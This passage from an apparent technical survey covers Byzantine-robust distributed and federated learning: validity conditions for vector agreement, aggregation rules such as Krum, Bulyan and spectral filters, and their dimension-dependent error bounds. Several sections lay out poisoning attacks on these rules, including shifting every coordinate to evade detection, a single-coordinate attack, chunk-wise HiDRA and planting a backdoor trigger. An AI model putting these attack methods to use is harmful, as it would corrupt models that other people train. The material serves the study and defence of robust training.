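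This condition preserves many properties that the honest inputs share. If a small step against each honest gradient lowers the loss, so does a small step against any weighted average of them. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with probability vectors. Three honest nodes hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a fourth node is Byzantine. If the nodes agree on each coordinate separately, they may end with (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry lies within the honest range for its coordinate, but the entries add up to 1/2, so this is not a probability vector and lies outside the convex hull of the honest inputs, where every vector's entries add up to 1.

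Suppose all nodes hold the same list of n vectors. Any n − f of them may be the honest ones, so the output has to lie in the convex hull of every group of n − f vectors. The points that meet this requirement form the safe area:

Safe = ⋂ conv(T), over all groups T of n − f vectors.

In one dimension, the safe area is the range of the numbers left after discarding the f smallest and f largest. In the earlier example with ten slopes, where the Byzantine worker sent −59 and f = 1, it runs from 0.6 to 1.2. In Vaidya and Garg's exact protocol, every node broadcasts its vector so that all honest nodes get the same list. Each honest node then uses the same fixed rule to pick a point in the safe area. This works whenever the safe area is not empty.

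### Four faces with no common point

With four nodes in three dimensions and f = 1, the safe area can be empty. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) are the corners of a tetrahedron. Each group of three vectors spans one face, and no point lies on all four faces.

The first coordinate is 0 on the face without the first corner, the second is 0 on the face without the second corner, and the third is 0 on the face without the third. Only the origin lies on all three of these faces. But on the fourth face the coordinates add up to 1, so the origin isn't on it, and the four faces have no common point. Any output of the nodes is therefore outside at least one face, and the corners of that face may be the honest inputs.

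The same construction works in d dimensions with d + 1 nodes. For larger f, placing f nodes at each corner shows that (d + 1)f nodes are too few.

One more node is enough, by Helly's theorem. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In d dimensions, if every d + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets share a point, then the whole family shares a point. On a line, for example, if every two intervals in a finite family overlap, then all of them share a point.

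Each group of n − f vectors omits f of the n. Any d + 1 groups together omit at most (d + 1)f, so if n > (d + 1)f, some vector belongs to all of them, and their hulls have at least that point in common. By Helly's theorem, all the hulls then have a common point. The nodes also need n > 3f to get identical lists, so the full condition in a synchronous network is

n > max(3, d + 1) · f.

Vaidya and Garg prove this with a related result, Tverberg's theorem. Any (d + 1)f + 1 points in d dimensions can be split into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. Removing any f vectors affects at most f groups, so at least one group stays complete and the shared point is still in the convex hull of the remaining vectors.

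In an asynchronous network, a node can wait for only n − f vectors, and f of those may be Byzantine. It has to consider every group of n − 2f among them, and the same counting gives n − f > (d + 1)f, or

n > (d + 2) · f.

Mendes and Herlihy studied the asynchronous problem in the same year as Vaidya and Garg. The tetrahedron also shows why five nodes are too few for this problem in three dimensions. Four nodes have the corners as their inputs, and the fifth is silent. It may have crashed, or it may be honest but slow while one of the other four is Byzantine. For each of the four, any one of the other three could be Byzantine, so it must output a point that lies on all three faces meeting at its corner. The only such point is the corner itself, so the four nodes never get closer together.

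### Millions of dimensions

Under convex validity, training ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million parameters, would require more than 23.5 million nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node and more than 47 million to tolerate two. In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) consider this setting to be of theoretical interest only, since models usually have far more parameters than there are machines to train them.

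Arrangements like the tetrahedron are normal when d is much larger than n. Ten gradients computed from different samples are almost always the corners of a nine-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. The ten faces that each omit one corner have no point in common, so the safe area would be empty in almost every round of training, even if all ten nodes were honest.

Even when the safe area exists, finding a point in it can take a lot of computation. Vaidya and Garg express the search as a linear program, with a separate set of weights for each group of n − f vectors. In three dimensions with 13 nodes and f = 3, there are 286 groups, and the program has 2,863 variables and 4,004 constraints. With 41 nodes and f = 10, there are 1.1 billion groups. For ResNet-50 with the minimum number of nodes and f = 1, the program would have about 5 × 10¹⁴ variables.

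*Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) reduces this work by computing the safe area only in the first round. In later rounds, each node averages the vectors it has accepted, and the other nodes check that it used vectors accepted in the previous round. The greatest distance between accepted vectors at least halves in each round.

If the nodes have an external test for valid inputs, this protocol can skip the safe area and needs only n > 3f in any dimension. The output lies in the convex hull of all valid inputs, including any from Byzantine nodes. For gradients, this guarantee is no stronger than the test. If the nodes accept every vector of length at most 10, the protocol guarantees only that the output has length at most 10.

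### Faster convergence under convex validity

Approximate agreement on vectors was also slow until recently. In one dimension, each round can halve the honest range. The first protocols for vectors shrank the spread by a factor that approached 1 as n or d grew. In 2018, Függer and Nowak found a factor that depends on neither, √(7/8), or about 0.935. Melnyk (2026), in *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls*, lowered it to 1/√2, or about 0.707, in both synchronous and asynchronous networks. The protocols measure the spread in slightly different ways, but the table gives a rough comparison for 100 nodes in 20 dimensions:

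| Protocol | Factor per round | Rounds to shrink the spread 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and Garg | 1 − 1/n | 688 |
| Mendes and Herlihy | 2 to the power −1/d | 200 |
| Függer and Nowak | √(7/8) | 104 |
| Melnyk | 1/√2 | 20 |

In Melnyk's protocol, each node computes the safe area of its list, finds the smallest ball that contains this area, and moves to the ball's centre. The centre always lies in the safe area, so the output satisfies convex validity.

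The proof compares this ball with the smallest ball around all the honest vectors, which has centre O and radius P. Let m and r be the centre and radius of one node's own ball. The safe area lies inside the honest ball. It also has a point at distance r from m that is on the side facing away from O, since otherwise a smaller ball would do. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖m − O‖² + r² ≤ P².

The safe areas of all honest nodes also have a common point q. This is because the broadcast step makes every node's list part of one global list, whose safe area lies inside each node's own. Since q is in every node's ball, ‖m − q‖ ≤ r, and therefore

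‖m − O‖² + ‖m − q‖² ≤ P².

Therefore, m is at most P/√2 from the midpoint between O and q. This midpoint is the same for every honest node, so all their new vectors lie in a ball of radius P/√2 around it.

Melnyk also shows that this protocol can't do better. Suppose four honest nodes hold the corners of a square, and the other honest nodes are at its centre. Four Byzantine nodes send vectors far beyond the four sides, and each corner node accepts one of them. The corner nodes then move almost to the midpoints of the sides, which form a new square smaller by a factor of √2. The Byzantine nodes can repeat the attack on the new square in every round. The best known lower bound for any protocol is still ½, so a faster protocol may exist.

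### A valid vector can be far from the mean

Convex validity ensures that the output is a weighted average of honest vectors, but learning needs something close to their plain average. Cambus and Melnyk (2023), in *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, measured how far apart the two can be. Any set of n − f vectors could be the honest ones, so the mean of each such set is a candidate for the honest mean. The centre of the smallest ball containing all the candidates has the smallest worst-case error, which equals the ball's radius. An algorithm has approximation factor α if its output is always within α times this radius of the honest mean.

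No algorithm that satisfies convex validity can guarantee a factor below 2d, as Cambus and Melnyk proved. A small example shows how this can happen. Five nodes, one of them possibly Byzantine, hold these vectors in three dimensions:

(0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (100, 0, 0), (100, 1, 0), (100, 0, 1).

The first coordinate of the honest mean is 75 if one of the vectors at the origin is Byzantine, and 50 if one of the other three is. An output near 62.5 would be off by only about 12.5 in either case. But the safe area contains only the origin, which may be 75 away from the honest mean. If the nodes had only the first coordinate, the safe area would run from 0 to 100, but the differences of 1 in the other two coordinates shrink it to a single point.

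### One coordinate at a time

Box validity is a weaker condition that requires the output to lie in the smallest axis-parallel box containing the honest vectors. The nodes can meet it by running one-dimensional agreement on each coordinate separately, which needs only n > 3f, halves the range in each round and takes little computation.

Box validity does not preserve properties that depend on several coordinates at once, such as probabilities adding up to 1. It can also allow a gradient step to be reversed. Suppose three honest nodes hold the gradients (3, −2), (−2, 3) and (0.5, 0.5), whose mean is (0.5, 0.5), and a Byzantine node sends (−2, −2). The coordinate-wise median of the four vectors is (−0.75, −0.75), which points in the opposite direction to the honest mean, so a step against it goes uphill. The median still satisfies box validity because −0.75 lies between the honest values −2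 and 3 in each coordinate. Convex validity would have prevented this, because every vector in the convex hull of the honest gradients has a positive inner product with their mean.

Box validity also depends on the choice of axes. If the nodes rotated their coordinate system before running the protocol, they could get a different result.

Box validity, however, allows a better approximation of the mean. Cambus and Melnyk gave an agreement protocol for n > 3f that satisfies it with an approximation factor of at most about 2√d, compared with at least 2d under convex validity. For ResNet-50, 2√d is still about 9,700. In practice, the number of nodes gives a tighter limit. Cambus and colleagues proved in 2025 that with a trusted server and fewer nodes than dimensions, the factor is at most 2n, or 20 for ten nodes.

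Some loss is unavoidable under box validity. Suppose ten nodes, one of them possibly Byzantine, each hold a ten-dimensional vector with a 1 in a different coordinate and 0s elsewhere. In each coordinate, the node with the 1 may be Byzantine, in which case all the honest values are 0, so the output has to be 0 everywhere. If one node is Byzantine, the honest mean has length 1/3, so the output is 1/3 away from it. Without box validity, an output could be within 0.105 of the honest mean whichever node is Byzantine, so the factor is at least about 3.2. If these vectors were gradients, the zero output would stop training, although every honest gradient has length 1.

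### Balls instead of hulls

*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) proposed ball validity, a condition that doesn't depend on the axes. It requires the output to lie in the smallest ball that contains the honest vectors. This ball contains their convex hull, so ball validity is weaker than convex validity.

Ball validity solves the problem of the tetrahedron, since the point (¼, ¼, ¼) lies on none of the four faces but is well inside the smallest ball around each of them. In general, though, it doesn't remove the dependence on d. The 2026 paper proves that no algorithm can satisfy ball validity when n ≤ (d + 1)f − d, provided that f ≥ d − 1. For example, 109 nodes are too few when f = 10 and d = 11. They are also too few in higher dimensions, since the vectors may be 0 in all the extra coordinates. The theorem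 rules out little when there are very few Byzantine nodes, and nothing of interest when f = 1.

A small relaxation avoids the problem. Let r be the radius of the honest ball, and allow the output to be up to c · r from its centre. With a trusted server and n > 2f, some c below √2 is achievable in any dimension. The server computes the smallest ball around every group of n − f vectors, then picks the point that minimises the largest ratio of its distance from a ball's centre to that ball's radius. With ten nodes and f = 1, the paper's formula gives c of at most 1.34.

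This guarantee also applies to learning. The honest mean lies in the honest ball, so the output is within (c + 1)r, or about 2.4r, of it. This bounds the error in the descent inequality however the honest gradients are arranged.

Several existing rules satisfy relaxed ball validity. For ten nodes and f = 1, the proven value of c is 1.22 for minimum-diameter averaging and 2.25 for the geometric median. Box validity ensures only c = √d, which is about 4,850 for ResNet-50.

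In return, ball validity may not preserve a coordinate on which all honest vectors agree. If they are all 0 in some coordinate, every point in their convex hull or box is also 0 there, but the ball can contain points that are not. A protocol with ball validity could therefore change a parameter that every honest vector would leave unchanged.

### Vector agreement with n > 3f

A server produces one output, but nodes without a server have to bring their vectors together over several rounds, and each round could move them farther from the original inputs. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) solves this problem for synchronous networks with n > 3f. Each round of its protocol multiplies the radius of the honest ball by at most √3/2 ≈ 0.866. Every output stays within a distance of √6 ≈ 2.45 times the original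 honest ball's radius from that ball's centre. The condition n > 3f and both bounds are the same for every dimension d.

When n > 3f, any three groups of n − f vectors have a vector in common, because together they omit at most 3f. The smallest balls around any three groups therefore share a point. Helly's theorem would need this for every d + 1 balls. Milentijević and Schmid prove a substitute that works in any dimension: if every β balls in a finite family share a point, then enlarging all the radii by a factor of

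√(β / (β − 1))

gives the whole family a common point. For β = 3 the factor is √1.5, or about 1.22. For β = 2, which n > 2f ensures, it is √2, the same as the limit for a server.

The proof is easiest to follow when all the balls have radius 1. We enlarge them until they first share a point x, and call the new radius λ. Consider the unit vectors from x towards the centres of the balls that only just reach it. Some weighted average of these vectors must be zero, since otherwise moving x slightly would allow a smaller λ. If we draw β of them independently with the same weights, the expected squared length of their average is 1/β, because they are independent and have mean zero. So for some choice of β balls, the squared length is at most 1/β. The average squared distance from any point to the centres of these balls is then at least λ²(1 − 1/β). Before the enlargement, these balls shared a point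 at most 1 away from each centre, so λ²(1 − 1/β) ≤ 1, which gives the stated factor.

The protocol then resembles Melnyk's. Each node finds the smallest ball containing the intersection of all the enlarged balls and moves to that ball's centre. The honest ball may drift as it shrinks, but it shrinks enough that a ball with the same centre and √6 times its radius always lies inside the corresponding ball from the round before.

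When n is just above 3f, shrinking the radius by a factor of 1,000 takes 49 rounds. The results improve when Byzantine nodes are rarer, because more groups have a vector in common. With ten nodes and f = 1, each round multiplies the radius by 0.75, and the outputs stay within 1.6 times the original radius.

An asynchronous version needs n > 4f. It can be much slower, with a convergence factor of about 0.968 per round, and its outputs may lie up to 6.3 times the original radius from the centre. But it compares well with earlier methods for averaging agreement in large networks with many Byzantine nodes. If D is the greatest distance between two honest vectors, the radius of the honest ball is at most D/√2, so the mean of the outputs is within (6.3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 5.2 times D of the honest mean. With 1,000 nodes and f = 200, the corresponding constant is 28 for the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast,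 and minimum-diameter averaging has no guarantee. The smaller constant also applies to learning, by the equivalence theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues.

Milentijević and Schmid counted communication rounds and did not try to reduce the computation in each round. A node has to consider every group of at least n − f vectors, which is even more groups than the safe area requires. The protocol is therefore practical only when f is small or someone finds a faster way to compute the common region. The guarantee is also relative to the radius of the honest ball, which grows like √d when every coordinate is equally noisy.

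## How small disagreements in many coordinates hide a large error

With a trusted server, n > 2f workers are enough in any dimension, and nodes without a server can avoid the (d + 1)f requirement by requiring only ball validity. The error can still be large, because the guarantees limit it only to a multiple of the spread of the honest vectors, which grows with d.

If every coordinate of an honest gradient has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d, because the squared errors add up over the d coordinates. With d = 10⁶ and σ = 0.01, honest gradients are about 10 from the true gradient and about 14 from one another, although hardly any coordinate is off by more than 0.05.

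A Byzantine worker can send the true gradient with 10 added to one coordinate. This vector is also 10 from the true gradient and about 14 from every honest vector, so a rule that only compares distances can't distinguish it from an honest one. But the error in that coordinate is 1,000 times the usual noise. If the true gradient has length 1, the error is ten times as long, and the descent inequality no longer guarantees progress. (f, κ)-robustness allows an error this large, because the honest variance is 100 and a rule with κ = 1 may therefore be off by 10. Gaucher and colleagues remark that such definitions obscure the dependence on the dimension.

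### Krum and its noise condition

For each of the n vectors, Krum finds the n − f − 2 nearest others and adds up the squared distances to them. This sum is the vector's score, and Krum outputs the vector with the lowest score. In the earlier example with ten slopes and f = 1, the slope of −59 has a score of about 25,000, while 1.0 has a score of 0.2.

Krum ignores the more distant vectors because a score that counted all distances would always select the vector nearest the overall average. One Byzantine worker could then move that average far away by sending a remote vector, and a second could get its own vector selected by sending exactly that average.

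Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum satisfies their cone condition if n > 2f + 2 and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where g is the true gradient. Here η(n, f) is not the step size but a constant that depends only on n and f:

η(n, f)² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)).

For n = 20 and f = 4, the constant is about 9.55. In the example, σ√d is 10, so the gradient would have to be longer than 95.5.

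If the gradient has length 1, the workers have to reduce their noise by a factor of 95.5. Noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so each worker needs a batch about 9,100 times as large. In general, the required batch size grows in proportion to d.

Krum may still work when the condition fails, because conditions of this type are sufficient but not necessary, as *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out. Several other rules, including the trimmed mean, have a condition of the same type, each with its own constant. Nobody has found necessary conditions, so these sufficient ones are the only theoretical test for this kind of resilience. When a rule fails the test, one has to use attacks to find out what happens.

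### A large error in one coordinate

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed an attack that exploits the √d margin. The attacker averages the honest gradients and adds a number γ to one coordinate, choosing the largest γ for which the server's rule still selects the resulting vector. All f Byzantine workers send this vector.

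Sending copies widens the margin under Krum. Suppose n = 2f + 3, so that each score counts f + 1 neighbours. A Byzantine vector has f − 1 exact copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add anything to its score. All f + 1 neighbours of an honest vector add to its score. If the noise is equal in all coordinates, Krum selects the Byzantine vector as long as

2(γ² + dσ²) < (f + 1) · 2dσ²,

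or γ < √f · σ√d. With 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, the attacker in the example can add 52 instead of 10.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on two small image classifiers. The first had about 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With 27 Byzantine workers out of 57, they attacked Krum and the medoid, which is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. They stopped the attack after 50 training steps, but neither model recovered in the next 950. The second had a million parameters and sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. With 18 Byzantine workers out of 39 and an attack that never stopped, Krum lost 33% of accuracy and the medoid produced no useful model. Minimum-diameter averaging withstood the attack in both tests, with 5 Byzantine workers out of 11, but it failed on CIFAR-10 when the initial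 learning rate was five times as high.

These results are compatible with the convergence theorems, which guarantee a small gradient but not a good model. A large error in one parameter can move θ into a region that ordinary training would rarely reach, where the honest gradients may lead only to a poor minimum nearby.

How far the error moves θ depends on the learning rate. In another MNIST test, with 9 Byzantine workers out of 39, Krum and the medoid failed at an initial rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack, but training became too slow to be useful.

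### Bulyan

The same paper proposed a defence called Bulyan, which works in two steps:

1. The server runs Krum (or a similar rule), sets the selected vector aside, and repeats this on the remaining vectors until it has selected n − 2f.
2. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

The second step defeats the attack on one coordinate. In each coordinate, it discards the 2f values farthest from the median. At least f of these are honest, and every value it keeps is at least as close to the median as they are. The median lies between honest values because most of the selected vectors are honest. A value 1,000 standard deviations away is therefore discarded.

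El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the expected distance from an honest value is at most of the order of the total noise divided by √d. In the example, this reduces the possible error in one coordinate from about 10 to about 0.01. They assumed that the noise is spread fairly evenly over the coordinates.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 because the vectors left after the first step must still contain a clear honest majority. With 39 workers, it tolerates 9 Byzantine workers, whereas Krum's condition allows 18. In tests with 9 Byzantine workers, Bulyan under attack was as accurate as plain averaging with no attack. With no attack, Bulyan learned more slowly than averaging when batches were very small, but the difference became minor at 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

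A later version, Multi-Bulyan, averages more of the vectors to reduce noise. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) report in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that it trains about (n − 2f)/n times as fast as averaging when there is no attack, or 54% as fast with 39 workers and f = 9. They also argue that weaker rules may be good enough against attackers with modest resources. With 100 workers and a billion parameters, computing the most harmful acceptable vector to nine decimal places would take about 10²⁰ operations per step. But an attacker hardly needs that much precision, and by the same formula a precision of 1% takes 10¹³ operations, which a modern GPU can do in about a second.

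### A small shift in every coordinate

Bulyan keeps the error in each coordinate near σ, but an error of σ in each of a million coordinates again has a total length of 10. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses this in a counterpart to the previous attack. Every Byzantine worker sends the honest mean shifted by z standard deviations in every coordinate, with z around 1.

With z = 1, each value the attackers send looks ordinary, since about a third of honest values are farther from the mean. The whole vector is about 10 from the true gradient and 14 from each honest vector, and these distances are typical of an honest vector too. But honest errors point in random directions and largely cancel over many workers and rounds, while the attackers can push in the same direction every round, so their error is a bias that doesn't cancel.

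To control a coordinate-wise median, the attackers need a few honest values farther out than their own. With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, they need two, because 26 workers make a majority. Baruch and colleagues calculate that a shift of 1.75σ is then possible. This seems slightly too high, since on average only one of the 26 honest values lies that far out, and about 1.4σ would be safer for the attackers. The attackers can estimate the mean and σ from gradients they compute honestly on their own data, so they don't have to see the other workers' gradients.

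In one test, a fifth of about 50 workers shifted every coordinate by 1σ while training a CIFAR-10 model that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack:

| Rule | Share of accuracy lost | Accuracy left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant) | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The robust rules did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. Averaging dilutes the shift to 0.2σ, while Krum may select a Byzantine vector and use it unchanged. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine. Bulyan's first step can also help the attackers, because it uses Krum, which readily selects their vectors. If 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine, they can supply 12 of the 27 vectors that reach the second step. Plain averaging is still not a solution, because a single worker can make it useless with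 a different attack.

Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor with shifts of at most 0.2σ. The models trained with the three robust rules gave the attackers' label to 81–95% of CIFAR-10 images that had a bright square added in the corner. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only to 52–56%, which might not arouse suspicion.

### Averaging out the noise

Both attacks hide in the honest workers' noise, so less noise leaves less room for them. Larger batches reduce noise but require more computation. Momentum achieves a similar effect by reusing old gradients. Each worker sends

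m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) g_t

instead of its latest stochastic gradient g_t, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If θ barely moves, this is a weighted average of many gradients at nearly the same point, and the noise eventually shrinks by a factor of √((1 + β)/(1 − β)). For β = 0.99 the factor is 14, so the noise in the example falls from 10 to 0.7. A batch 199 times as large would have the same effect.

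The drawback of momentum is that it lags behind the true gradient, because it includes gradients computed at old values of θ. On a smooth loss, the lag is small if the steps are small. Farhadkhani and colleagues balance the lag against the noise reduction by setting β² = 1 − 24Lη, where η is the step size, so β approaches 1 as the steps get smaller. They proved that with this choice, if f < n/2 and all honest workers draw from the same data distribution, the average squared gradient tends to zero like 1/√T over T steps. Unlike Krum's original theorem, this one doesn't require the gradient to be large compared with the noise.

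The number of steps needed for a given accuracy still grows in proportion to the dimension d, because the bound is proportional to the total noise σ√d. Ordinary SGD has the same dependence even when every worker is honest. The trimmed mean adds a factor no larger than the smaller of √d and 2√(n − f). With 20 honest workers, the second limit is about 9, regardless of model size.

In Farhadkhani and colleagues' experiments, 5 of 25 workers attacked a CIFAR-10 model and 5 of 15 attacked an MNIST model. With momentum (β = 0.99), every rule that met their definition of resilience came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, under four attacks including that of Baruch and colleagues. Without momentum, the Baruch attack still did serious damage. A rule that did not meet the definition failed on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum, so momentum alone was not enough.

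In *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018), the server identifies attackers by keeping a running average of all the gradients each worker has sent. After T rounds, an honest worker's average should be within a distance of order 1/√T of the average true gradient. The server permanently excludes any worker whose average is farther away. A second test applies the same idea to the inner products of the gradients with θ's displacement from its starting point.

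For smooth convex losses, the number of rounds has no extra factor of d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 300 rounds for 100 workers, a tenth of them Byzantine, and a target excess loss of 0.01, compared with 200 rounds without Byzantine workers. With the same simplifications, the coordinate-wise median needs about 100 million data points per worker when d = 10⁶, compared with 300 here. Alistarh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra rounds caused by Byzantine workers. But their result doesn't cover neural networks, and it treats the maximum length of the noise as a constant, although that length also grows like √d if every coordinate is equally noisy.

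*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) extends the use of momentum. Workers apply momentum twice, first to their gradients and then to the resulting average, and send compressed messages. If each average gives its newest input a weight of 0.1, the noise in a new gradient enters the result at a hundredth of its length, which also reduces the error from compression.

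*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies robust aggregation of momentum to Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's parameters as a matrix and equalises the momentum's strength across directions before each step. The proof has to measure an error matrix by the sum of its singular values instead of its ordinary length (the Frobenius norm). For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, this sum can be 32 times the length, so an error spread over many directions measures larger than an equally long one concentrated in a few.

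### Filtering by direction

Statisticians call a version of this problem robust mean estimation. An adversary replaces a share ε of a set of vectors, and the task is to estimate the mean of the distribution that produced the originals. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that the coordinate-wise and geometric medians can both have errors of order εσ√d, even with unlimited samples. For Gaussian noise, the best possible error is of order εσ in any dimension. With ε = 0.1 and the numbers used above, these errors are 1 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

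The Tukey median has the smaller error because it is close to the median in every direction, not only along the axes. Computing it is NP-hard in general, and efficient methods with an error independent of d appeared only in 2016.

These methods look for groups of outliers, because in high dimensions an individual outlier may be impossible to recognise. To shift the mean by δ, a share ε of the vectors must lie on average δ/ε away in a common direction. This raises the variance in that direction by about

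ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε.

In the attack that shifts every coordinate by σ, all the Byzantine vectors lie 10 away from the honest mean in the same direction. If they make up a tenth of the vectors, the variance in that direction is 9. The honest noise alone has a variance of 0.0001 in any given direction, so the attack stands out clearly. A spectral filter finds such directions as follows:

1. It computes the mean of the vectors and the direction in which they vary most, which is the dominant eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
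2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest vectors would produce, it stops and returns the mean.
3. Otherwise, it measures how far each vector lies from the mean in that direction and removes vectors with a probability proportional to this distance. It always removes the farthest one. Then it returns to step 1, since other attackers may be hiding in another direction.

As long as the corrupted vectors have a large effect, the filter removes more of them than honest ones on average. Losing a few honest vectors does little harm if no small group of them has much influence on the mean. The final error is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the honest vectors in their most variable direction. If the noise is equal in all directions and there are enough vectors, this is close to σ rather than σ√d. Gaucher and colleagues show that measuring variation in this way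 can also remove up to a factor of √d from the error of Byzantine-resilient training.

The filter also works in practice. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reported the first experiments with it. The filter's additional error was barely distinguishable from ordinary sampling noise, while the errors of competing methods grew with d.

The obvious implementation of the filter is too slow for large models because the covariance matrix has d² entries. Some systems therefore split the coordinates into chunks and filter each chunk separately. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) introduced HiDRA, an attack that adds as much bias to each chunk as it can without the filter removing it. The errors in the chunks combine as errors in single coordinates do, so with 1,000 chunks, the total error is about 32 times the error in one chunk.

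*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) avoids splitting vectors into chunks by projecting them onto a small number of random directions, proportional to log d, which roughly preserves the distances between them. Its filter, RandEigen, looks for the direction in this smaller space in which the vectors vary most. It stops when the largest variance stops falling, so the server doesn't have to know in advance how much honest vectors vary. RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the original filter with 1,000 coordinates and more than 300 times as fast with over 8,000. It countered ten attacks, including HiDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

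The proof for RandEigen covers only ε up to 1/12, although the filter worked in tests with up to 20% corrupted vectors. The constant in the error bound is √20 · (2/ε + 2), which is 116 for ε = 1/12 and grows to about 900 for ε = 0.01. The guarantee gets weaker as attackers become rarer, so it is probably far from the best possible. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might succeed without biasing the mean by much in any single step.

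### What remains with a few dozen workers

Keeping the error independent of d requires many vectors. Diakonikolas and Kane give a sample size of order d/ε² for the Gaussian case, which is 10⁸ vectors for a million parameters and ε = 0.1. In distributed training, each worker supplies one vector per round, and there may be only 30 workers.

With so few vectors, the honest ones can't have a small variance in every direction. The h honest vectors vary in at most h − 1 directions, and their total variance of about dσ² is spread over these. The largest variance in any direction is therefore at least about dσ²/h. With 27 honest workers, this gives a standard deviation of at least 1.9 instead of 0.01. Measuring by direction therefore gives a value at most √27, or about 5, times smaller than the total noise of 10, instead of 1,000 times smaller.

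Byzantine workers can use this variance to avoid detection. If three out of 30 workers shift every coordinate by σ, they are detectable because they produce a variance of 9 in their direction, while the honest maximum is around 4. If they shift by half as much, the variance is 2.25, so the filter does not remove them. They then bias the mean by 0.5 in every round, which is half the length of the true gradient in the example.

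The proven bound for RandEigen is useless at this scale. With 36 workers, three of them Byzantine, it allows an error of about 200, although a single honest vector is only about 10 from the true gradient. The experiments suggest that RandEigen may do much better than its bound.

More data per worker makes up for a lack of workers. Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, analysed a spectral filter for R workers that each use batches of b data points, with up to a quarter of the workers Byzantine. Apart from differences between the workers' data, the squared error is of order

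σ²/(bR) + σ²dε′/(bR),

where σ² here stands for their bound on the variance of one stochastic gradient and ε′ is slightly larger than the Byzantine share. The first term is the ordinary noise of SGD. The second comes from the Byzantine workers and is dε′ times as large, or 100,000 times for d = 10⁶ and ε′ = 0.1. Larger batches reduce both terms, so here too the dimension returns as a demand for more data.

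*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable formula. It puts the error at order σ√(εd/N) for coordinate-wise rules and σ√(ε/N) for filtering, where N is the number of data points at each node. For a million parameters, the error would be smaller with filtering by a factor of 1,000. This can hold only if there are also enough nodes, by the argument about directions above.

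### Gradients with fewer effective dimensions

A large number of parameters may be less of a problem if honest gradients vary mainly in a few directions. In *SpectralKrum* (2025), which relies on this, the server estimates a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the honest updates, filters out vectors far from it, and combines this filter with Krum's selection. In tests with seven kinds of attack and eight other robust rules, the method helped when the attack added variance outside the subspace but gave no advantage when the malicious gradients lay inside it. An attacker who knows roughly what honest updates look like can therefore still hide an error inside the subspace, though with fewer coordinates to use.

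A stronger result holds for sparse linear models, in which only s of the d parameters are nonzero. For example, a genetic trait may depend on 20 genes out of a million candidates. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, Wang, Zhang and Li (2026) aggregate the workers' gradients with a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. One trusted machine then fits the model to its own data, using the aggregated gradient to correct the fit and a penalty to set unimportant parameters to exactly zero. The penalty removes small errors in the many irrelevant coordinates before they can add up.

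With the trimmed mean, the final error is of order

√(s log d / N) + α√(s log d / m),

where N is the total number of data points, m the number per worker, and α the share of values trimmed at each end, which must be at least the Byzantine share. An earlier method of the same kind had an error that grew like √d. For s = 20 and d = 10⁶, s log d is about 276, so replacing d with it reduces the error by a factor of about 60.

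The trimmed-mean version of the theorem requires s log d to be smaller than √m, which here means more than 76,000 data points per worker. The median version needs only a few hundred, again ignoring constants. Both versions need a starting estimate that is already sparse and fairly accurate. Wang and colleagues add that the Byzantine share is usually unknown, which makes it hard to decide how much to trim. Their theorems also assume that all workers draw data from the same distribution, so honest gradients differ only through sampling noise, which more data can reduce.

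## When honest workers have different data

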